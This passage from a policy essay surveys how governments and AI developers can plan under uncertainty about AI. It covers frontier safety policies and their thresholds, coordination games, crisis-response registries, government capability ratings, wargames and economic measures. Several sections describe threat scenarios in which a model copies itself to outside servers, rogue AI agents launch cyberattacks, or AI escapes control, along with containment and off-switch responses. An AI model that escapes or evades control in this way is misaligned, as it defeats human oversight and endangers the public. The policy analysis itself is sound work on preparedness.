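In practice, Dutch planners have left out some parts of the method. *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans, 2021), based on 14 interviews and a study of policy documents, found that the official pathway maps showed only the preferred strategy, without signposts or transfer stations. Local water authorities and municipalities hardly used scenarios and mostly planned for an average rise in sea level. The ministry's list of heights has since supplied some of the missing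 tipping points, at least for major national works.

The latest six-yearly review shows how long preparation can take. The ministry expects to replace the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam between 2070 and 2100 because of its age rather than rising seas. Yet in September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, said preparations should start now, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). He also asked for annual spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%. The costs that an adaptive plan postpones can still be large. Verdaas also wants both new pumps and a fuller IJsselmeer, a compromise missing from the simplified 2013 map.

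Sea level is an unusually good signpost because it changes slowly, anyone can measure it, and nobody profits from hiding it. People planning for AI have none of these advantages. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers that would force governments to revise plans that assume slow progress: AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They warn that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. AI companies are best placed to measure the second trigger, but each has commercial reasons not to share the figures.

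### AI developers' if-then commitments

The leading developers already have plans like this. If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specific safeguards in place before it continues. In pathway terms, the capability threshold is the tipping point of the present safeguards, and the stronger safeguards are the next line on the map. If the stronger safeguards aren't ready, the fallback is to pause.

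*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares the main frontier AI safety policies. Anthropic's uses AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's uses "High" and "Critical" risk levels, and Google DeepMind's uses Critical Capability Levels. The policies also name who decides and what documents they need, such as a report on the model's capabilities. Mengesha credits the policies with firm commitments to stop or withhold a model when the required safeguards are missing.

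That description fits the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

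On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different one. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, published risk reports with outside review, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

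Critics focused on the commitments that had been removed. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

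Competition was already a weak point in the older arrangement. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. He thinks this is the right kind of mechanism because it is conditional and public, but says it only loosens commitments. Such a clause is defensible because if one company stops and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous model from a less careful developer. But if every company reasons this way, the first to drop its safeguards frees all the others to do the same.

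An honest revision can also be better than a promise that the company would break. Other developers and governments may rely on a commitment to pause, and they are worse off if they discover during a crisis that the company won't keep it. The objection to the February change is that a commitment made in advance is useful because it binds a company when stopping has become expensive. If the company can rewrite the commitment as the threshold approaches, it has only stated its intentions. By July, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy, and before the August risk report it had updated its threshold for automated AI research.

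### Crossing a threshold in November

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes that threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment, filed on November 10, it said it had met the threshold.

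The company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. One day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

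Using expectations was sound planning, because a trigger has to leave enough time to prepare before the tipping point. A company that waited until it could observe doubled progress would have little time left. But an expectation is a judgement by people inside the company, which outsiders can hardly check.

An outside review suggested that the signal may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before the company declared the crossing. No disaster resulted, but the possible delay matters because the gains from an adaptive plan depend on detecting changes in time.

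METR had much better access than outsiders usually get, including a private version of the risk report, but readers of its work had less. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The measurements that would let the public verify a safety trigger may also help rivals reach it.

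On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

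He presents these steps as voluntary actions towards principles he proposes for legislation, so they look more like new management decisions than responses prepared before the threshold. The pause on releases comes closest to a proper if-then rule because it has a stated condition for ending, though the word "improve" gives the company wide discretion over when that condition is met.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is much shorter than the six-week pause because only one training run stops, while smaller-scale research continues. Critics can fairly conclude that the delay gives society almost no extra time to prepare. It could still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks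 to fix security problems that it would otherwise have carried into the next model.

### A danger that nobody can locate

If a slowdown by one company achieves so little, several companies would have to act together. Mengesha cites an experiment published in 2014 by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg that helps explain why this is hard. Players in a game about climate change could invest together to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they were unsure where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome.

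A small invented example shows how this can happen. Five developers can each spend up to 10 units on safety. If their total spending falls below a threshold, a disaster occurs and each of them loses 20 units. Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 25, and each developer spends 5. A developer that keeps its 5 units causes the disaster and loses 20, so no developer gains by cutting back alone.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50. Each unit of spending lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 to the developer that pays for it and 2 to the group. Developers that consider only their own costs therefore spend nothing. Each of the five then loses 20, although all would have been safe if each had spent 10.

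If research narrows the range to between 20 and 30, each unit spent within it lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and is worth 2 to the developer that spends it. Cooperation can then hold again, with each developer spending 6. Better measurement of where danger begins may therefore give rivals a selfish reason to keep their safeguards, as well as helping a company time its own.

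The experiment is only loosely comparable to AI development. AI developers are few, can talk to each other and face governments that can punish them. They also disagree about whether a threshold exists, whereas the experimenter tells players the rules of the game. These differences could make cooperation easier or harder, so the experiment is better evidence of a mechanism than of how AI companies will behave.

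### A registry of responses

Mengesha's main criticism is that the companies' policies focus on prevention and neglect what to do when it fails. Each company has triggers for its own models, but nobody has agreed who does what if, for example, a model copies itself out of a company's control and then fails to improve itself further. A cyberattack that disables safety controls in a biology laboratory would fall between two of the categories in the companies' policies. Companies and officials would have their most important conversations for the first time during such a crisis.

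He argues that companies underinvest in this preparation because everyone benefits from a coordinated response, while the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby. Vague plans also give managers more freedom when they negotiate with regulators and rivals. Other dangerous fields have partly solved the problem with fixed procedures. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency.

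He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for every relevant scenario, specifying the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and revise the library after drills and real incidents. The library could be public while the plans stayed restricted.

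In the scenario of a hidden failure at the benefits agency, the model's developer might plan to switch the model off within an hour of finding a serious fault. The agency might plan to recall its caseworkers over two weeks, while the AI agents continue to handle simple claims. Each plan makes sense alone, but together they leave claimants without payments for 13 days or more. Neither organization would discover this from its own scenarios. If they compared plans, the developer could keep an older model available, or the agency could hold more staff in reserve.

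Mengesha also wants incentives. Good plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond may matter most. In the five-developer example, when the threshold could be anywhere, a unit spent on safety returns only 0.4 to the developer that spends it, so each developer is tempted to spend nothing even if it knows the others' plans. A penalty of more than 0.6 for each unit withheld would remove that temptation. A registry that only shares information would help most where the parties already want to act together but don't know how, as with the agency and its supplier.

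Rivalry between states makes a global registry unlikely, so Mengesha suggests starting within one country, between allies, or in a single sector, with procedures compatible enough to be combined later. He answers the objection that nobody could enforce it by arguing that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice. He also says the registry could fail if organizations file plans they have no means or intention of carrying out, if companies push the panel towards convenient scenarios, or if everyone mistakes a filed plan for readiness.

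Regular drills would expose some of these failures. His minimum version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a crisis. A useful first exercise for the benefits agency would be to ask its supplier to switch the model off on an ordinary working day.

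## Which responses to AI risk hold up across many scenarios?

Before a government can test a plan with a drill, it has to choose which capabilities to pay for, and it may choose the wrong ones. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials had not planned for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this oversight made the response to COVID-19 ineffective. In their August 2026 pilot study, they looked for government capabilities that would be useful in many different AI crises.

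### Rating capabilities against 28 crises

The team used its 28 scenarios of loss of control, concentrated power, biological threats and cyber threats. The loss-of-control scenarios differ in whether few or many actors have the dangerous capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The cyber scenarios differ in whether anyone intends the outcome, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether AI acts without human approval.

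A government capability pairs a function with a target, such as "cut off" with "computing power". The team listed 65 of these pairs and rated 13 of them on five criteria.

| Criterion | Rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes or no | Does the crisis create a need for the capability? |
| Deployable | Yes or no | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? |
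| Necessary | Yes or no | Would the response fail without it, or without measures that depend on it? |
| Effectiveness | 1 to 3 | From no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis |
| Externalities | 1 to 3 | From money and effort only to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on bystanders |

Timing affects the ratings because an early shutdown usually does more good than a late one, so raters split each scenario into a series of moments. They judged a capability at the earliest moment when it was needed, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target.

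Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers, and a rater is assessing the capability to cut off computing power. The rater might call it applicable and necessary but not deployable, because the government would need legal powers and contacts at the cloud companies beforehand. The rater might also score it 3 for effectiveness, and 2 for externalities because other customers would lose service too.

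Mengesha and colleagues then applied five decision rules, each a different test of whether a capability is useful in a scenario. The last column shows the results of applying these rules to the invented ratings.

| Rule | The capability must be | Cutting off computing power |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful | Passes |
| Decisive only | Fully effective and not severely harmful | Passes |
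| Do no harm | At least partly effective, at no cost beyond money and effort | Fails |
| Load-bearing | At least partly effective and necessary | Passes |
| Worst case | Load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human existence | Passes only if the escaped model is that dangerous |

A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes, so this is a form of robust satisficing. The team also calls the load-bearing rule "minimax", but unlike the usual minimax rule, it does not compare worst payoffs.

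### Coordination ranks high, but containment ends crises

Two coordination measures, mobilizing the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which institutional mobilization scored just 0.04 (one of 28 scenarios), while containing the deployment of an AI system rose to 0.32 (nine scenarios), the highest score. Getting the right ministries to work together helps in most crises but almost never ends one, whereas shutting down a deployed system ends some crises but is little use in others.

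Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings remain this stable with more raters, a government could start preparing before it settles its attitude to risk. But some of the stability comes from how the rules are defined. Any scenario that counts under "decisive only" or "do no harm" also counts under "no-regret", because the stricter rules only tighten one of its conditions. The "load-bearing" rule is a more independent test because it ignores side effects and depends on whether the capability is indispensable. Coordination also ranked high under that rule, which is better evidence that its ranking is stable.

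Four of the 13 capabilities were needed only in existential scenarios: containment of computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. The other nine were already useful in less severe global catastrophes. Preparing for the worst outcomes might therefore add only a short, specific list of measures. This result is fragile, because only seven scenarios were existential and the team had not rated the severity of its cyber scenarios.

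Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, with up to 12 of the 13 capabilities necessary at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, it would have all 12 ready only 28% of the time. The team concludes that a government with a partial set may effectively have nothing. That may be too pessimistic, because a capability counts as necessary even if it only supports an indispensable one. The "Winning the AGI Race" scenario had no indispensable capability. Perhaps the list lacked the right one, or perhaps an emergency response cannot solve that problem.

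The team judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. The gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentrated power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyber threats (36%), where existing institutions could do some of the work.

Their most practical advice is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check its working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps cost relatively little. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built such networks only after the crisis had begun.

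### How far to trust the pilot

A full assessment would need 1,820 pairings of a capability with a scenario, and the pilot covered at most 364. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, giving each capability at most two. They call the results "arguably underpowered" and treat the specific ranking as tentative. Any of the 52 unrated capabilities could outrank those now at the top. The researchers also tried language models as raters, but say the models first need to be validated against expert judgement.

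Every scenario counts equally, so the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. A larger problem is that every scenario is a crisis. When the team compared its collection with the five British scenarios for 2030, each crisis fitted at least two of them, but most fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn. A measure that is "no-regret" across these crises could still waste money if AI progress slows and no crisis comes. The externalities score covers the harm from using a capability, but not the cost of keeping it ready for years. This omission hardly matters for naming a lead institution, but it matters a good deal for a permanent team that can shut down data centres at an hour's notice.

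### Crises played around a table

Another way to find useful preparations is to put experts in a simulated crisis and note what they wish they had. RAND does this with its "Infinite Potential" games. It has run hundreds of them for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format. Players act as the US president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players work out what the crisis means, discuss options from their staffs and advise the president on a response. In Two Moonshots, they first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support.

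*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In that scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

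| Scenario | Games | What players wanted beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Means to check claims about AI progress; a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Fast AI and cyber analysis; tougher critical infrastructure; a detailed response plan |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Biological surveillance and early warning above all; monitoring of proliferation; more intelligence work |

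The players asked most consistently for information. In Robot Insurgency, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. No response was robust across all three possibilities, but being able to identify the attacker was useful in each.

An invented example shows how much that ability could help. Suppose the right response is worth 80 points and the wrong one, such as retaliating against China for something a rogue agent did, is worth 10. With two equally likely culprits, a government that guesses averages 45 points. If it can identify the culprit 90% of the time, it averages 73. Better attribution makes the wrong response less likely, but doesn't reduce the harm if it happens.

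More information would not have settled every disagreement among the players in Two Moonshots. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead wanted faster and more aggressive action. Better intelligence could narrow the dispute over the size of that lead, but how much danger to accept for an advantage is partly a question of values.

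*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven, Smith and Sytsma, 2026), which RAND published in November 2026, synthesizes 26 games about economic and social disruption. People from government, business and civil society played the two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The synthesis concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. It also sets out the capabilities and prepared responses that players considered necessary for a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse.

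Other organizations could share this work with governments. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests that employers, unions, philanthropies and community groups could plan for job changes, retrain and redeploy workers, strengthen local resilience, and give people credible information about AI. When the benefits agency's caseload doubles, a local charity that can help people complete their claims might be as useful as another AI agent.

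Players' requests are limited evidence of what would work. A game about an escaped virus naturally leads people to ask for disease surveillance, and players do not have to give up other programmes to pay for it. Requests that recur across different crises are therefore more informative than the highest priority in any one crisis. Support for international cooperation also appears outside RAND. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games of "Intelligence Rising" over four years, and identified cooperation between countries as crucial for reducing catastrophic risks and races between developers as destabilizing. A game's rules can build in such a finding, but this one agrees with the pilot's high rating for joint international action.

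### Matching economic policy to the size of the shock

Governments have to prepare for very different economic futures. The Anthropic Institute working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three of them for the United States. With modest change, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. With substantial change, GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4%. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

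In October 2025, Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which groups ideas from economists and policy researchers by the scale of disruption they seem to suit.

| Scale of disruption | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly any | Training grants; tax incentives to keep and retrain workers; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for AI infrastructure |
| Moderate | Assistance for workers displaced by AI; taxes on computing power or AI output |
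| Fast-moving | National wealth funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; other new ways to raise revenue as AI's share of the economy grows |

This grouping is a sensible way to avoid building a new tax system for a small shock. But "nearly any" scenario here means nearly any level of economic disruption. Faster permits for AI infrastructure might help growth at every level of disruption, yet they would speed up the dangerous race in Take-Off. They would also benefit the company that published the list. Training grants help a displaced bookkeeper who can move into another occupation, but they help much less if AI is taking over that occupation too.

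Google DeepMind researchers looked for a policy that could work at every level of economic disruption, from mild shocks to a hypothetical economy without human labour. Their paper *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 measures for labour, welfare and taxation, and recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

Under a negative income tax, people with low incomes receive money from the government, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. If the basic payment is G and it shrinks by a fraction t of each pound earned, someone with earnings y receives

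G − ty, as long as the result is above zero

Suppose a guaranteed income scheme pays £12,000 to someone with no earnings and reduces the payment by 50p for each pound earned. Someone who earns £10,000 then receives £7,000, and payments stop at earnings of £24,000. Spending stays low if AI displaces few people and rises automatically if it displaces many. Officials do not need to forecast job losses or prove that AI caused a particular one.

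Funding the payments is harder. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45%, which cuts the income subject to payroll taxes by a quarter if the economy stays the same size. Rapid growth could make up for this, but not if much of the profit goes abroad, as in the British Transformation Economy scenario. The benefits agency would then be unable to fund the payments, even though its payment formula worked.

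The DeepMind paper's ranking also relies on an automated evaluation by multiple AI agents, which may share blind spots. An essay with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), evaluates 11 policies for their effects on democratic agency and on welfare and resilience. It considers feasibility separately from durability across scenarios, which is useful because a policy that would work in every scenario may have no chance of being enacted.

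### What to start now and what can wait

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by the evidence that should prompt them. Investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about AGI timelines. Safety and security measures should follow developments in AI capability, with attention to whether a new capability changes the risk, for example by helping cyberattackers more than defenders. Workforce policies can wait for observed market effects, such as job losses and changes in productivity.

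Waiting makes the most sense when a policy is expensive and quick to introduce. A negative income tax is expensive but slow to set up, since the government needs current earnings records, a way to pay people without bank accounts, and staff to correct mistakes. If building this takes three years and mass displacement takes two, a government that waits for job losses will be late. GovAI's *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* summarizes testimony to US lawmakers that uses a historical scenario and two AGI scenarios, one more aggressive than the other. It recommends starting on the administrative infrastructure now and designing reforms flexible enough to work in all three. A benefits agency could follow this advice by testing whether its payment system can handle three times the usual number of claims, long before anyone decides how large the payments should be.

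Waiting is also risky when the evidence can mislead. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) divides Anthropic's research by how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and effort can shift towards addressing misuse and the disruption AI causes in society. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but intensive research can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, so the company's job is to show this convincingly and raise the alarm.

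No single research programme is best in all three scenarios, so Anthropic favoured a portfolio. Research that reveals which scenario is true is useful in all of them, as attribution is in RAND's cyberattack game. But Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that developers should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario unless they have enough evidence to rule it out. Waiting for visible failures before responding would not protect anyone if the first clear failure were too severe to recover from.

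### Resilience or nonproliferation?

The biggest disagreement about robust AI policy is whether governments should restrict access to dangerous AI or prepare society to withstand it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology much more slowly than inventors improve it. They also say that policymakers who are unsure about this should prefer measures that still help, or at least do little harm, if their view of AI is wrong.

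In their view, nonproliferation fails this test. It means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models, for example through licences or restrictions on open-weight releases. The knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so governments would need ever stricter controls to keep up, and one leak could defeat them. The controls would also concentrate power in a few companies and leave many organizations dependent on the same models, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once.

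Resilience spreads the defence across many places, so that if one layer fails, others remain. A criminal with a powerful model still has to get a fraudulent message past email filters, browsers and bank checks. Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals include better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government, and stronger democratic institutions.

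RAND researchers have reached partly similar conclusions while taking AGI more seriously. In July, RAND (2026) argued that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so a country's gains from AI will depend on how much benefit remains after the harm from accidents and misuse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it down.

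Critics reply that resilience assumes people will survive the first failure and can learn from it. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the world should build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development internationally. Email filters and spare hospital beds would do little against a system that can outthink everyone trying to stop it. Governments that wait for proof of that danger before starting on the monitoring and treaties may finish too late. On this view, a strategy that works in nine of ten scenarios isn't robust if the tenth ends in extinction.

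Invented payoffs help to locate the disagreement.

| Strategy | AI remains a normal technology | AI could escape control; restrictions hold | AI could escape control; restrictions leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonproliferation | 40 | 60 | 0 |

Both strategies score 0 in the worst case, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret favours nonproliferation, which has a maximum regret of 40 against 60 for resilience. If restrictions could never hold, the middle scenario would disappear, and resilience would do at least as well in both of the others. The critics therefore need to show that restrictions would work, as well as that AI might escape. Their opponents also rely on an assumption about the middle scenario. If resilience could score more than 20 points there, perhaps by limiting what an escaped system could reach, minimax regret would favour resilience again.

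Neither side can settle these values with existing evidence. METR's estimate that AI had already sped up research at Anthropic counts against the expectation that AI will develop like an ordinary technology. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals and courts will adopt AI, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Whether restrictions would hold depends heavily on rival states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the race as a series of formal games to find each side's likely actions and possible paths to cooperation. Such games can show what would make a deal stable, but governments would still have to find out whether their rivals see the payoffs the same way.

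The two camps agree on more than this table shows. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides supported transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to build the capacity to track the industry. They also agreed that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. People who expect very different futures rarely endorse the same measures, so their agreement is stronger support for these measures than either group's endorsement alone.

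An off switch could also be a partial compromise if governments built it but did not use it yet. It would preserve the option of a halt while leaving ordinary AI available to defenders. However, a state that can switch off everyone's AI can also switch off its opponents', so the switch could add to the danger in a scenario of concentrated power.

### Where each measure fails

The measures with the broadest support are mostly cheap ways to find out what is happening and decide who will act. Stronger measures tend to have fewer supporters and more serious side effects.

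| Measure | Support | Where it fails or does little |
|---|---|---|
| A lead institution for each crisis, with contacts in place | Mengesha and colleagues | Crises that only rapid containment can stop |
| International cooperation | Mengesha and colleagues; Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Futures in which rival states distrust each other too much to act together |
| Ability to identify attackers and check claims about AI | Smith and colleagues; Predd and colleagues | Rogue agents that have already spread too far to stop |
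| Reporting and auditing of AI companies | Narayanan and Kapoor; AI Futures Project members | Failures too fast, or too well hidden, for anyone to report in time |
| Biological surveillance and early warning | Shenk and colleagues | Crises without a pathogen |
| Tougher infrastructure and layered defences | Smith and colleagues; Frelinger and Mueller; Narayanan and Kapoor | An AI system able to defeat every layer |
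| Retraining | Anthropic's 2025 collection; Cibralic and colleagues | Extreme automation, when the new jobs disappear too |
| Negative income tax | *Economic Policy for AGI*, the DeepMind paper | Mass displacement while profits go abroad untaxed |
| Containment of models and computing power | Mengesha and colleagues, mainly for the worst cases | Copies already beyond reach; a government that abuses the power |
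| International restrictions and an off switch | Barnett and Scher | Widespread evasion; a future in which AI is an ordinary technology and the restrictions mainly entrench a few companies |

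## Can planners do without probabilities?

The choice between resilience and nonproliferation would be easier if governments knew how likely AI is to escape control. Many planners refuse to estimate that probability. Their critics reply that anyone who picks a strategy has already assumed one, perhaps without noticing.

### Why leave them out?

Assigning probabilities to scenarios may lead officials to plan only for the most likely one. If the Government Office for Science gave its Augmented Growth scenario a 40% chance and its other four scenarios 15% each, a busy department would probably prepare for Augmented Growth, even though there would be a 60% chance of something else. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes the tendency to treat a number that stands for an abstract idea as a fact about the world. It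 adds that analysts who think their job is to reduce uncertainty may understate it, or concentrate on the parts they can measure precisely.

Experts also disagree about the odds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. An average hides the disagreement. If half the experts put the chance of a disaster at 5% and the other half at 55%, the average is 30%, which none of them believes. Politicians can also pick the experts whose odds suit their values.

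The third objection is that some outcomes depend on what the planner does. In spring 2026, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This forecast is useful to an AI company, but for a minister who would sign the restriction, it is partly a forecast of her own behaviour.

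The benefits agency has a version of this problem, because audits make a hidden failure at scale less likely. It can ask for separate odds under each strategy. Suppose the chance of a hidden failure is 10% with staged deployment, and the other three scenarios in the deployment table are equally likely. Staged deployment then scores 55 points on average, and full deployment does better only if its own chance of hidden failure is below 25%. This works well for a small agency, but a government whose decision would also change what rival states and companies do would need odds for each of their reactions.

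### Can more data help?

The Government Office for Science's claim that data and calculation cannot resolve uncertainty was too strong in the agency's case, and a fair amount of evidence now contradicts it in general. In 2025, the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems, settled the question 14 years before the deadline. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

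People can also put reasonable odds on many other events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. This exception is important because most planners who worry about AI work in such areas.

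Knowing whose odds to trust is harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 answers to 38 questions and found that superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall. But according to Todd, superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did.

Data helps less with politics and the economy. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI earned them mostly by predicting capabilities, and that their political and cultural predictions have done worse. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) notes that standard economic models give ambiguous predictions about how AI will spread through the economy. The Office's claim is therefore wrong about capabilities over the next year or two, but much more reasonable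 about international cooperation in 2030. Its scenarios combine both, so the Office could put odds on the capability scores and none on the cooperation scores, which is close to what climate scientists ended up doing.

### The climate scenarios of 2000

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Its experts built them with six computer models and said it was impossible to give any scenario a likelihood.

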